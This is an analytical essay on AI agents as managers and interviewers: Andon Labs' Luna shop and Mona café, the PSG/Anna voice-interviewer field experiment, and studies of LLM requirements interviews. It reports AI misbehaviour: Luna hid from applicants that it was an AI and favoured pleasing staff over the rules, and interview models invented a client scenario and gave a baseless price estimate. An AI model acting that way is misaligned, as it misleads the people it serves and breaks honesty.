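The Next Web collected several smaller mistakes. They look equally silly, but they probably have different causes.

| What happened | Awareness that was missing | Where the fault probably lay |
|---|---|---|
| Luna ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 it didn't need on the shop floor. | The purpose of the task: the bathroom needed one. | The model, which had no sense that the number was strange, or that customers might find the display strange. |
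| Luna chose a painter in Afghanistan to paint the shopfront in San Francisco. | The physical setting. | A website's location menu, where Afghanistan comes near the top, and then the model, which didn't check. |
| The moon face in the shop's logo came out slightly different on each product and on the mural. | Its own past decisions. | The image software, if it drew the face afresh each time and did not reuse a stored file. |
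| An employee could not take a visitor's money while Luna was offline. | Who has authority. | The surrounding software, and the model, which had authorised nobody to take payments in its absence. |

The visitors who could not pay were John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess, a hospital in Boston. They came in June and offered cash, a card, PayPal and Venmo, but the employee did not have permission to accept any of them. Human managers also leave the store, but they first make sure that someone there can take payment. Torous and Noorily then spent about two weeks trying to buy two mugs by email. Payment links failed, Luna's instructions contradicted one another, and some of their messages got no answer. The mugs eventually arrived broken.

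Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona is in charge and the missing physical context is even more obvious. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the lab's account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because the fresh tomatoes kept spoiling. The baristas displayed Mona's strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame".

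Most cafés serve eggs, and Mona ordered as if for a typical café. Someone who had stood in the kitchen for a minute would have seen that it had no stove, and wouldn't have needed to write that down. A list of the equipment would probably have prevented the egg order, but not the dangerous suggestion about the oven, because Mona already had the relevant fact when it made that suggestion. Missing equipment doesn't explain the mistake with the tomatoes either. Anyone who has eaten a sandwich made with canned tomatoes could have warned Mona about them.

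Mona was much better at paperwork. It advertised for a barista, screened the applications, held the interviews and made the offers by itself, and the café passed a Swedish labour inspection, as Fortune reported.

### The handbook and the late worker

Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before it hired its staff. Under the handbook's attendance policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. One of its hires was then late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna took no formal action until someone at Andon Labs stepped in.

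The worker was on time for only six shifts, so the third late arrival came no later than the ninth shift. Unless the shifts were very far apart or Luna had excused some of the lateness, the handbook called for a written warning by then, with 14 shifts still to go.

Luna's records were incomplete as well. TechFeed, which summarises an article in The Decoder, reports that Luna logged only 6 of the 17 late arrivals. Six is already twice the number in the policy, so comparing even this partial record with the handbook would probably have been enough. On one shift, the worker was alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. There were other problems, including personal purchases on the company card.

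Nothing did, because the handbook had, in Andon Labs' word, "disappeared" from Luna's memory. The file still existed, and Luna found it when a person told it to search, but until then the software had not added it to the text the model reads. Luna had been able to work with the handbook earlier in the year. Moneywise reports that Luna updated the rules after security footage showed an employee on a smartphone during a quiet spell. The model could see that incident in an image, but lateness of this sort looks serious only when someone adds it up over many mornings, and no single message or image shows the total.

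Luna was unaware of its own past commitments, and its memory was the most obvious cause. But I doubt a manager needs a handbook to notice repeated lateness. A shop manager who had never written a policy would still be bothered by an employee who came late three times out of four, and talking to him is standard advice in the management guides in the training data. The lost document can explain why Luna didn't give the warning its policy required, but it explains less well why the lateness never came up at all.

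### Who decided on the dismissal?

In July a member of the lab's staff asked Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines, and then to think about whether the employee was "really the right fit". Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* adds that the staff member told Luna about earlier warnings, and that Luna first recommended a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after more prompting. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had suggested that someone tell the employee in a conversation, according to Pirate Wires (2026), which was more considerate than the voicemail Megan used to dismiss HurumoAI's intern.

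Luna's first recommendation deserves more credit than it has received. Its policy required a written warning before anything else, so a warning was correct if the worker had never received one, and dismissal was correct only if there had already been warnings. Accounts conflict on whether there had been. The Next Web describes progressive warnings and extra training over several months, while LobsterBlog reports that the lab's two agents forgave all 27 late arrivals on record without a single warning. The warnings may have been informal, or they may have come from the lab. Either way, the right recommendation depended on a fact that Luna should have had in its own files and apparently got from the person asking the question.

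The question was also leading. People who ask a manager whether somebody is really the right fit usually think the person isn't. A model with assistant habits is likely to pick up on that, so its answer may reflect the question more than the employee's suitability. LobsterBlog goes further and concludes that the human manager had made clear that termination was the desired outcome, and that Luna complied.

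In the blog post that The Star quotes, Andon Labs calls the dismissal the first by an AI boss that it knows of, but acknowledges that it was "a single event" and that the lab had to remind Luna to act. The lab had not been sure that current models would make such a decision. It replayed the scenario with other models and found that the most advanced ones would have reached the same decision, while weaker ones would have hesitated more. This makes it less likely that the recommendation was a quirk of one model. It doesn't show how much the prompting mattered, because the same leading question may have influenced the other models too. To test that, the lab would have to keep the model and the record of lateness fixed and change the question, for example by asking the model only to compare the record with the handbook.

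"We saw that a human boss would probably fire them much sooner," Petersson told Business Insider. He does not think the experiment showed AI managers to be more ruthless than people. He is less sure that this will hold for future models, since developers increasingly train models to pursue goals, and he told TIME that people may not want to live in a world where ruthless models can fire them.

The critics mostly object to the word "fired". Corbeels (2026), in *AI-Informed Dismissal*, points out that humans shaped the decision and carried it out, which leaves it unclear who is responsible. If the dismissal was unfair, Andon Labs could point to Luna's recommendation, but Luna can't be held accountable. In this case the lab is legally responsible because it is the employer. The Next Web expects a harder version of the question to arise when an ordinary company relies on an agent in the same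 way without researchers watching.

Goryachev makes a different point, which I think is more useful for understanding the failure. Luna had the policy, the shift records and the authority to act on both, but it did nothing until a person asked. Although it had lost track of the policy, nobody was stopping it from acting.

### Why Luna waited

Like HurumoAI's agents, Luna acted only when something triggered it. Its problem was slightly easier than Megan's with the intern's missing work, because Luna learned of at least some of the late arrivals. But each one came up as a small matter that needed only a short reply. "No worries" is a good reply to an employee who is running late. The model can give that reply 27 times, each time reasonably, and still leave the shop with an employee who is usually late.

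A human manager has the same small conversations, but she gets more annoyed each time, and she may realise while lying in bed that the lateness has gone on for weeks. Luna has no such idle moments unless someone schedules them. A modest change to the surrounding software would help a great deal. An ordinary program could count late arrivals over the last 30 days and, when the count reached three, send Luna the relevant page of the handbook. The program would need no judgement and would have alerted Luna by the ninth shift, but it would not help with problems that nobody had thought to count.

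According to TechFeed's summary, Andon Labs similarly found that current agents follow direct instructions but are poor at retaining knowledge over long periods and acting on their own initiative. The lab's earlier *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers the agents running its seven vending machines, described weak long-term planning and a tendency to please customers at the expense of profit. Project Vend, the office shop that the lab ran with Anthropic, had similar problems.

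Memory and triggers don't fully explain the leniency, because Luna and Mona were also lenient about matters directly in front of them. LobsterBlog reports that they approved every request for time off, including seven made with less than 48 hours' notice that left the store closed. They didn't need to search old files to see that the store couldn't open without staff. They also paid more than the market rate, and one of them offered to send an employee money through Venmo, although it had no Venmo account.

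In the worst of these decisions, Luna let an employee who was saving for a car work every day in May, as he or she had asked. This seemed kind, but it broke California labour law. Luna overlooked the legal rules, which exist partly to protect workers from what they themselves ask for. A model of this quality has almost certainly read about days of rest, so it probably had the information, but the friendly request didn't bring it to mind. Luna later wrote that it had been "optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one". The model may not have any real insight into why it agreed, but this describes a habit of AI assistants very well.

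Some evidence suggests that this leniency depends on how developers train a model. Andon Labs gave several models scenarios in which the interests of the employee and the business conflicted. GLM 5.2 sided with the employee 63% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74% of the time. LobsterBlog notes that these percentages don't show which model is the better boss. An employer can't solve the problem just by choosing the stricter model, because some requests for time off should be granted and some late workers have a good excuse.

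The people who work for these agents disagree about them. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes employees who found the experience "nauseating and disgusting". The employee who talked to Pirate Wires called it the easiest job he had ever had, under a manager who was "a damn near non-entity". He had no complaint about the dismissal, since his former colleague had been unreliable. He was more worried that Luna wasn't running the shop profitably.

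He had reason to be. In April Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders already thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By mid-August its $100,000 had fallen to $61,186. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* puts the loss at $62,000, which is apparently the amount left rather than the amount lost. It also gives the rent as $7,500 a month. If the rent comes out of Luna's budget, four months' rent would account for $30,000 of the $38,814 drop. The tablet that KQED photographed in December has a green button showing $26,247.21, with no explanation. If that is the balance, the shop had lost about another $35,000 since August, with a newer model in charge.

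## An AI interviewer tested on 70,000 job applications

Jennifer and Luna interviewed about 30 people between them, and no human interviewed similar applicants for the same jobs. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) compared human and AI interviewers, working with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits staff for other companies. Tens of thousands of applicants were randomly assigned to a human recruiter or an AI interviewer. Those assigned to the AI were more likely to get an offer, to start work and to be employed a month later.

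This test is the best evidence so far that language models can conduct job interviews. But the firm had first removed much of what makes interviewing difficult, and people still made every hiring decision.

In August 2025, after the study was complete, Brian Jabarian, an economist at the University of Chicago, accepted an unpaid advisory post at the firm as Chief AI Economist and renewed the research partnership for five years. The firm supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. The researchers registered their design and main outcomes in advance, but not their analyses of test scores or their survey of recruiters.

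### How the experiment worked

PSG recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The jobs are entry-level and pay roughly $280 to $435 a month. Many people apply and many leave soon after starting, so the firm does little screening before the interview. Between March and June 2025 it received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applications to an AI voice agent called Anna, 13,557 to a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

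A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. Anna always interviewed by phone, while human recruiters phoned some applicants and met others in person. Anna and the recruiters followed the same interview guide. Applicants who got through the interview took a half-hour test of English and reasoning. In all three groups, a human recruiter then reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether the applicant was good enough for an offer.

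The human and AI groups also differed in who judged the applicants. Human interviewers judged their own, but a rota assigned Anna's interviews to recruiters who had not been on the call. A recruiter who has just struggled through an awkward conversation might mark it more harshly than one who hears the recording later. A fourth group, in which one human interviewed and another judged, would have shown how much this mattered.

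### More offers, and more people who turned up

The percentages below are shares of all applications the firm assigned to each interviewer, including those that never led to a full interview.

| Outcome | AI interviewer | Human interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% | 12% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% | 18% |
| Still employed after one month | 5.42% | 4.62% | 17% |

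For every 1,000 applications, the AI interviews led to about 10 more offers and 8 more people still employed a month after starting. In a revision of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) again report 12% more offers, more job starts and higher retention. They also report that the people hired were no less productive.

The 17% gain in retention looks as if the AI had found more loyal workers. We can check this by splitting the gain into the steps between interview and first month. Each factor below is the AI group's rate at that step divided by the human group's rate, calculated from the published counts:

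$$\underbrace{1.119}_{\text{offers}}\times\underbrace{0.986}_{\text{acceptances}}\times\underbrace{1.065}_{\text{starts}}\times\underbrace{0.998}_{\text{staying a month}}\approx 1.173$$

Applicants in the AI group got more offers, accepted them slightly less often, and were more likely to start after accepting. About 82% of the people who started lasted the month in both groups. The finding that people interviewed by an AI were 6% more likely to stay applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started, although Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports it as applying to people who had started the job.

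After accepting an offer, recruits have to pass the client's checks and complete their training before they start, and many don't turn up. Of those who accepted, 73.14% started in the AI group and 68.75% in the human group. If recruiters had just been more lenient with Anna's applicants, we would expect a higher dropout rate in the AI group, but it was lower. This evidence is somewhat fragile. The difference is no longer statistically significant after adding control variables and accounting for the tendency of applicants with the same recruiter to have similar results. The gains across all applicants remain significant under the same test.

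The firm's recruiters had not expected this. In a survey of 173 of them after the experiment, 61% predicted that the AI's interviews would be of lower quality. For offer rates, 36% predicted a lower rate and 15% a higher one, while for retention, 48% predicted a lower rate and 13% a higher one. In Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025), Jabarian recalls that no one believed the AI could do as well as the recruiters. That overstates their doubts, since about half expected equal offer rates. Most of these recruiters had already evaluated some of Anna's interviews, and they may have remembered the calls that broke down when they made their predictions.

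### Calls that went wrong

The firm shared transcripts for 34,109 applications, and the researchers had another language model sort them by how the interview went. In 5% of Anna's calls, the applicant refused to go on talking to an AI. In another 7%, the system stalled, crashed or stopped responding. So about one call in eight failed in a way that could not have happened with a human recruiter.

Applicants were also unavailable more often when Anna called than when human recruiters did (14% against 9%), and more often distracted or unresponsive (12% against 7%). Phone lines failed about equally often for both. Altogether, roughly half of Anna's calls ended in one of these ways, compared with about a quarter of the recruiters' calls.

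Yet slightly more of Anna's interviews were comprehensive (42%, against 39% for human recruiters), meaning they opened and closed naturally and covered at least eight topics. Anna could have both more failed calls and more comprehensive interviews because it rarely ended an interview early when an applicant didn't meet a requirement, such as living close enough to the office. It did this in about 7% of its interviews, compared with about 25% for human recruiters.

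Half of Anna's interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones, and Jabarian and Henkel take this as a sign that the AI collected more useful information. But some of the gap must come from recruiters who saw no point in asking about salary once they knew the applicant lived too far away. Ending the call there is often good judgement, but it can be hasty, because an applicant who finishes the interview might mention that she is about to move.

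Anna did not need that judgement, since an unnecessary ten minutes of its time matters very little. A dropped call also matters little to a firm with tens of thousands of other applicants. But the applicant may well lose a job because of it, and that loss barely affects an average across the whole group.

### Did applicants prefer the AI?

Of the applicants who were offered a choice of interviewer and made one, 78% picked the AI, probably in large part because it was more convenient. They could schedule an AI interview for any time, but a human interview only when a recruiter was free. The firm also had Anna phone people who hadn't chosen, explain how it worked and ask which interviewer they wanted, so some of them chose while talking to the AI.

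Applicants who chose a human interviewer did slightly better on the tests, scoring 3.37 out of 6 in English against 3.14 for those who chose the AI. Luna had not disclosed that it was an AI, on the grounds that this might put off good applicants. These results suggest that the risk had some basis, although the difference is small and nearly everyone was willing to go ahead after hearing that Anna was an AI.

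In a follow-up survey, applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally, except that they found Anna less natural to talk to. Of those Anna interviewed, 3.30% reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by human recruiters. Only 14% of the people invited completed the survey, so these results are tentative. The difference in reported discrimination is consistent with Jabarian's statement to Chicago Booth Review that 80% of women chose the AI, compared with 76% of men.

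The AI didn't make hiring faster. Among successful applicants who had applied online, Anna's interviews took place sooner, but recruiters then took a median of 6.7 days to reach a decision, compared with 2.6 days when they had done the interview themselves. The median time from application to first day was 22 days with Anna and 19 with a human. The AI didn't necessarily save much money at Philippine wages either. The researchers roughly estimate that a human interview cost $2.48 and an AI one $1.30 to $3.03.

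### Why less variation helps

In the 2026 revision, Jabarian and Henkel attribute the AI's success to "controlled variance". Anna's interviews were more alike than the human recruiters' were, though Anna still adapted its questions to each applicant. On this account, the AI succeeded by asking applicants more similar questions, and was no better than a recruiter at understanding people.

The blog post *When Consistency Beats Intelligence* reports figures from a January 2026 version of the research. The correlation between the order of topics in the interview and the order in the guide was 0.53 for Anna and 0.33 for the recruiters. Anna's questions were also closer to those in the guide, with a similarity of 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the recruiters' questions. So even Anna departed from the guide quite often, but each of the 131 recruiters departed from it in a different way.

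A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that the impression an applicant makes in an interview is

$$S=Q+B+E$$

where $Q$ is how suitable the applicant really is, $B$ is the effect of how this particular interview went (which questions came up, and how much time was left for the answers), and $E$ is everything else, such as a bad night's sleep. If the three parts are independent, the share of the variation in impressions that reflects real suitability is

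$$R=\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_B^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

If all three variances are equal, $R$ is one third. Halving the variance of $B$ raises it to 40%, even though the interviewer is no better at judging applicants. The differences a recruiter sees between two applicants are then due more to the applicants themselves and less to their interviews.

This is the usual argument for the structured interview, which covers a fixed list of topics in a set order with limited room for follow-up questions. Jabarian and Henkel cite a 1994 meta-analysis by McDaniel and colleagues as evidence that recruiters detect talent better in structured interviews than in unstructured ones. The experiment did not test whether human recruiters could have matched Anna by sticking to their guide, because it had no group of recruiters who were told to do so. People who conduct hundreds of near-identical interviews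 probably find it hard to keep asking the same questions in the same way, and Jabarian's explanation on the podcast is that the AI "doesn't drift".

The recruiters' decisions fit the theory less neatly. If Anna's interviews were more informative, recruiters should have relied on them more, but they relied on them less and gave more weight to the English test. Among walk-in applicants, a one-standard-deviation rise in the interview score went with a 9.1-point higher chance of an offer when a recruiter had done the interview, but only 4.4 points when Anna had. The gap is smaller with control variables. Recruiters may have distrusted the AI, but they also gave the middle score to 68% of Anna's interviews, against 54% of their own, and a score that most applicants share is little help in choosing among them.

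Consistency also has a drawback that the formula leaves out. If Anna misunderstood applicants with a certain regional accent, it would probably misunderstand nearly all of them, whereas some of the 131 recruiters would understand them. These applicants' scores from Anna would be too low, and a second interview with Anna would seem to confirm the first.

### How the firm narrowed the job

PSG gave the model only one part of a recruiter's job, the part in which most situations are easy to foresee, whereas HurumoAI had an AI as its head of HR. Narrowing a role this way helps with edge cases because fewer of them come up and the model can leave many of the rest to someone else.

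The guide has at most 14 topics, among them the applicant's commute, education, work history, expected pay and possible starting date. For pay, the sample question gives the range for the job and asks what the applicant expects. If an applicant says she wants $200,000 a year, that answer goes into the recording, and a recruiter decides what to do about it. At HurumoAI, Jennifer made an offer in much the same situation. Anna doesn't have to work out who has the authority to raise the pay, because its task doesn't involve agreeing to anything.

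Jennifer also couldn't reliably tell whether an interview was over, and a set order of questions helps with this. An interviewer with a list can check what it has asked and what comes next, and the interview is over when the list is finished, so it needs much less of a sense of how the conversation is going.

At the start of the call, Anna says that it is an AI recruiter, asks whether the applicant has a couple of minutes, and invites questions about anything unclear. It explains that a human will review the recording and make the final decision. This opening heads off several awkward situations. An applicant who is driving can say so, one who objects to AI interviewers can leave, and one who wants to know at the end whether she got the job has already heard that Anna doesn't decide. Disclosure had a drawback, since 5% of applicants refused to continue, but Anna never had to invent an impostor,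 as Kyle did.

The job was also narrow. All 48 postings were for entry-level customer service, and most applicants were in their twenties. An interviewer who sees thousands of similar people for similar jobs will rarely come across a career that the guide doesn't fit. A phone call is also a fair sample of the work, so the recording is useful to the recruiter even if the questions are dull.

Finally, a recruiter reviewed each interview. If an applicant contradicted himself about why he left his last job and Anna moved on without noticing, the recruiter could still catch it. But reviewers miss things too. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, describes experiments by Takano in which human checkpoints reduced unsupported claims in résumés but did not remove every subtle error. And a review after the call can correct a decision, but it can't take back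 a question the interviewer has already asked, such as whether a woman plans to have children.

We can put rough numbers on the benefit by going back to the imaginary agent that had a 55% chance of getting 20 calls from applicants right in a row. Suppose that a fixed guide reduces the unusual calls from 5% to 2%, and that a reviewer catches and repairs half of the agent's errors on them. With the same error rates as before (1% on ordinary calls and 40% on unusual ones), the chance that a call leaves an uncorrected error is

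$$0.98\times 0.01+0.02\times 0.40\times 0.5=0.0138$$

and 20 calls in a row go right about 76% of the time. These figures are again only illustrative, but the improvement is as large as the one from raising the agent's success rate on unusual calls from 60% to 90%, and it doesn't require a better model.

### Was Anna a general-purpose model?

However, the firm also had a better-prepared model. Anna's language model had extra training on thousands of the firm's own interviews, and the speech recognition was built for Filipino English. The software gave the model the relevant job description again at every turn, and a separate layer blocked anything off-topic or against the rules. Replies took between 0.4 and 1.8 seconds. Jabarian and Henkel describe this as an investment far beyond paying for access to an ordinary model.

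Jennifer, by contrast, was a general-purpose model with a role prompt and a video avatar. Anna's extra training was not quite full role training, because the model learned from records of interviews. As far as the paper describes, it did not learn from how the people it interviewed turned out. But it had seen thousands of examples of the exact task, presumably including many with bad phone lines and confused applicants.

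The experiment shows that an AI can interview well, but not which part of the arrangement was responsible, because the setup for every applicant in the AI group included the guide, the extra training, the guardrails and the human reviewer. A useful follow-up would randomly assign applicants to either the specially trained model or a general-purpose model with the same guide and reviewers but no extra training. If the two did equally well, an employer could get most of the benefit by writing a good guide. I suspect, though the data can't confirm it, that the guide and the reviewer account for much of the result, because they remove the kinds of situation that went wrong at HurumoAI.

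### Senior jobs, unusual applicants and AI that decides

About 30% of the questions were open-ended, such as why the applicant wanted the job, and the rest had clear expected answers. Jabarian told Chicago Booth Review that the more senior the job, the less likely today's AI is to do well. In an interview for a finance director, the best question often can't be written until the interviewer has heard the previous answer, and a fixed guide then starts to get in the way.

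We can also learn very little about unusual applicants from the experiment, despite its size. Suppose 1% of applicants had a trait that Anna could not cope with, such as a stammer, and none of them got an offer. At the human group's offer rate, they would lose about 35 offers among the 40,103 applications. That would lower the AI group's overall offer rate by 0.09 percentage points, while the measured gain was 1.03 points. So Anna could have failed all of these people and still clearly outperformed the recruiters. To find such failures, researchers would have to look at the group separately, which requires knowing who was in it.

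We also don't know what would have happened if Anna had made the decisions too. Humans decided in every group, and they did more than approve what the AI gave them, since they changed how much weight they put on the interview. An AI that decided alone would have to interpret the odd answers that Anna could just record. The firm would also have trouble noticing if the AI wrongly rejected someone.

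*Better Together* (2025) moves a step in that direction. In one experiment, the researchers added a structured AI interview to a regular hiring process. The AI asks the questions and also writes a report summarising the applicant's skills for the recruiter, so it has already done some of the judging.

If an extra interview like this improves hiring, part of the gain may have nothing to do with the AI's skill, because applicants who complete an extra interview probably want the job more than those who don't. *Better Together* acknowledges this problem and describes another experiment that helps separate the two effects. The researchers advertised four jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview, which 1,108 completed, about a quarter. Recruiters who saw the AI's reports picked applicants with weaker résumés but higher AI skill ratings than recruiters who didn't see them. The reports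 changed whom recruiters chose, but the AI's own ratings can't show whether those applicants were better.

Another way to narrow the role is to remove the conversation. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) uses a field experiment to study asynchronous interviews, in which applicants submit answers on a website without talking to anyone, and the use of AI to assess those answers. Without a live interviewer, applicants cannot interrupt, change the subject or ask to swap roles. But they also cannot find out whether they have misunderstood a question, and if an AI scores the answers, it still has to handle the hard cases during the assessment.

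A short phone call with a clear purpose isn't always a good job for an AI. Jabarian and Henkel mention a 2025 experiment by Choi and co-authors, *How Good Is AI at Twisting Arms?*, in which AI callers were less effective than people at collecting debts. Job interviewing and debt collection both involve large numbers of similar calls, but a job applicant wants the call to succeed and will put up with an odd question or a clumsy pause, while a debtor usually wants to get off the phone. The collector has to persuade the debtor to pay, and must judge whether a promise to pay next week is sincere. An interviewer like Anna can record a doubtful answer and leave it for a recruiter, but a debt collector generally has to respond while the debtor is still on the line.

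## AI interviewers when the questions cannot be fixed in advance

PSG could give Anna a list of topics because it wanted to learn the same things about every applicant. Many interviews begin without such a list because the interviewer has to find out something nobody has written down. For example, before a company builds software for a ski resort, an analyst interviews the manager about what the software should do. The manager knows how the resort works but has never had to explain it to a programmer, and the analyst doesn't yet know what to ask about.

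Software engineers call this a requirements interview. Researchers have listed the typical mistakes and written practice scenarios with known answers, which makes it a convenient test for AI. So far, language models write good individual questions, but they are much less reliable at working out what they still need to learn.

### Follow-up questions one at a time

In *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with trained interviewers. They hired four people with at least two years in software jobs, trained them, and had them hold fourteen 20-minute interviews about how people find apartments, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics. The researchers then picked 20 follow-up questions from the transcripts, gave GPT-4o the conversation up to each one, and had it write its own. One group of 64 raters scored the model's questions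 and another 64 scored the interviewers', on a six-point scale. GPT-4o's questions averaged 5.0 for relevance, 5.1 for clarity and 4.8 for encouraging an informative answer. The interviewers' questions averaged 4.8, 4.9 and 4.6, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Next, the researchers collected 14 common mistakes from earlier work on interviewing, such as using jargon, asking for two things at once, or letting a contradiction pass. A human analyst checked 30 of the interviewers' questions for each mistake and, when they found one, wrote a question that avoided it. GPT-4o did the same. Raters compared 128 pairs of these questions and thought GPT-4o's avoided the mistake better in 87 (68%). They also rated GPT-4o's questions higher out of five for relevance (4.4 against 3.5), clarity (4.5 against 3.9) and informativeness (4.1 against 3.6).

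The analyst had the tiring job of writing well over a hundred questions for interviews that somebody else had conducted. GPT-4o also had to avoid only one mistake at a time, whereas a working interviewer has to avoid them all. When Shen and colleagues asked it to avoid all 14 at once, 28 of its 30 questions avoided at least 11, but only one avoided them all, by the model's own assessment. Its most common failure was not asking about alternatives, which is hardly surprising, because no short question can ask about alternatives, clear up a contradiction and bring out an unstated assumption all at once. A good interviewer picks one of these, depending on what the interview has yet to establish.

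The raters could not judge that choice, since they saw only an excerpt and a question, and nobody answered the new questions. Shen and colleagues found that 104 of 146 follow-up questions needed no more context than the last thing said, and they suggest that a model may therefore need only a short stretch of conversation to match a human. But they measured the context a reader needs to understand a question, and an interviewer may need much more to choose it. Nearly half the questions needed no context. These included changes of topic, which an interviewer makes after deciding that one subject is finished and another matters more.

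### A short prompt and a long prompt

Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025), in *LLMREI*, had GPT-4o conduct whole interviews. Their participants, mostly computer science students, played the client in one of two written scenarios, a hair salon with 8 requirements or a ski resort with 12. In 16 interviews, the model had a three-sentence prompt to bombard the client with questions, one or two at a time. In the other 17, it had a long prompt with a five-step interview guide and advice on professional conduct.

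GPT-4o did slightly better at the main task with the short prompt, finding 60.94% of the requirements fully and another 12.76% partly. The difference from the long prompt was not significant, although GPT-4o never uncovered two of the salon's requirements with the long prompt. About 60% of its questions under the short prompt built on the client's answers or introduced a new idea, compared with 43% under the long one.

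Participants who reviewed one another's interviews found somewhat fewer common mistakes with the long prompt. They disagreed that a given mistake had occurred in 64% of their ratings, compared with 59% for the short prompt. The model was also more likely to end with a summary, as the long prompt required, and less likely to ask very long questions. The guidance improved the behaviors it mentioned, but it also made the questions more standard. Standard questions suited Anna, whose guide listed nearly everything the firm wanted to know, but a guide to good interviewing can't list what a particular ski resort needs.

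Korn and colleagues report that the model made about as many mistakes as students who had received interview training, but they do not say how many requirements those students found. They also judged the requirements from the interview summaries alone. Unlike real clients, their participants had just read a description of what they were supposed to want.

Assistant habits caused trouble from the start. In early trials the model kept waiting for the client to take the lead. The researchers had to add an instruction to make it ask about the business, but some of the habit remained. When one participant couldn't describe how a customer would make a booking and asked for help, the model supplied a complete scenario, beginning with the home page. A requirement obtained this way reflects a typical booking site more than the client's business. When participants seemed short of time, the model quickly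 wrapped up, sometimes without summarizing or asking who else it should talk to. It also gave one client a baseless price estimate for the project. In each case the model did what suited the person in the conversation, although the interview was for the engineer who would have to build the software.

The researchers also trained an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on transcripts of 50 student interviews. It asked unclear questions, sometimes lost track of the interview's purpose, and once switched to another language. It may have picked up the students' nervous way of speaking. Training on only the ten best interviews worked better, but not as well as either prompt with GPT-4o.

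### Requirements the client doesn't mention

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models might do better. *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them as interviewers on 101 planned websites. Another language model plays the client. It begins with a brief description from which the researchers have removed about six details, then answers relevant questions truthfully but never volunteers a missing detail. The interviewer can take up to 20 turns.

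DeepSeek V3.2 did best but found only 32% of the missing requirements. GPT-5.2 found 13% and Claude Opus 4.5 found 8%. No model found more than about 1% of the requirements for visual style. Almost everyone who orders a website cares what it looks like, and a web designer would routinely ask about this.

The models were also poor at determining when to stop. GPT-5.2 used nearly all 20 turns in almost every interview, while GLM-4.7 stopped after about four, with most of the requirements still missing. When GPT-5.2 reasoned before each question, it stopped after about eight turns but found slightly less. Jennifer had similar trouble determining whether an interview was over.

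These percentages may be unreliable, because the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. Claude Opus 4.5 took about six turns per interview, and Jin and colleagues report that about half of its exploratory questions uncovered a missing requirement. That would be roughly three requirements out of six, not 8%, unless many questions uncovered the same one. The general pattern is therefore more reliable than the ranking.

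The test with a simulated client was also harder than the one with students. In *LLMREI*, the model asked a student playing the ski resort's manager how many staff would use the system and what access they needed. The student answered and added that staff should be able to check their own department's stock at the other resorts. People often tell an interviewer more than the question asks, which may largely explain why an older model appeared to find twice as much.

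One way to help is to give the model an organized set of topics to ask about. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *From Chat to Interview*, had a model read descriptions of websites and arrange the requirements they usually include into a tree. The tree runs from broad aspects, such as content and style, through functions such as search, down to details such as sorting rules. During the interview, the software scores the branches for relevance, drops those the client has ruled out and selects a detail that nobody has discussed, so the model only has to word the question. On the same 101 websites, this raised the share of missing requirements found by up to 33% over earlier methods.

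The tree settles in advance most of what the model should ask, much as PSG's guide did for Anna. But it comes from other people's websites, so it probably helps least with what is unique to this client. Developers can also train an interviewer to choose its own questions.

### A good reply can be a poor question

An AI interviewer can ask a series of reasonable questions and still miss the information it needs. Suppose a model is interviewing the owner of a hair salon about booking software. The owner says that customers phone, the receptionist writes the appointments in a book, and Saturdays are chaos. The model asks what makes Saturdays so chaotic, and the owner describes ringing phones and a full waiting room. The model then asks how the staff cope, and the owner talks about the cake they bring in. After ten minutes, the model has collected many details about Saturdays but hasn't found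 out how the software should take a booking.

An experienced analyst might have asked what Dana checks before she says yes to a caller. She works out in her head when a stylist can cut one customer's hair while another's colour is developing. The owner never mentioned these overlaps because, to her, that is how a salon works. Software that gave each stylist one customer at a time would lose the salon a lot of business.

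We can write the difference between the two questions as a formula. Let $G$ be what the interview has to establish and $h$ the conversation so far. The value of a question $q$ is the amount of uncertainty about $G$ that the answer $a$ is expected to remove:

$$V(q)=H(G\mid h)-\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[H(G\mid h,q,a)\big]$$

Here $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, and $\mathbb{E}_a$ is an average over the answers the owner might give. If four booking rules are equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits. The question about Dana settles which rule is right, so it removes all 2 bits. The question about Saturdays gets a longer answer, but it removes none of the uncertainty if the owner would have said the same thing under all four rules. To recognize this, the interviewer has to keep track of $G$, and the owner's last answer contains no reminder of it.

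Under the scoring guide in *SparkMe* (2026), a paper on AI interviewers for research, experts separately score how well follow-up questions build on what the participant has said and how well the interviewer develops important answers. The question about Saturdays would get top marks for the first. The second score depends on which answers are important for the purpose of the interview.

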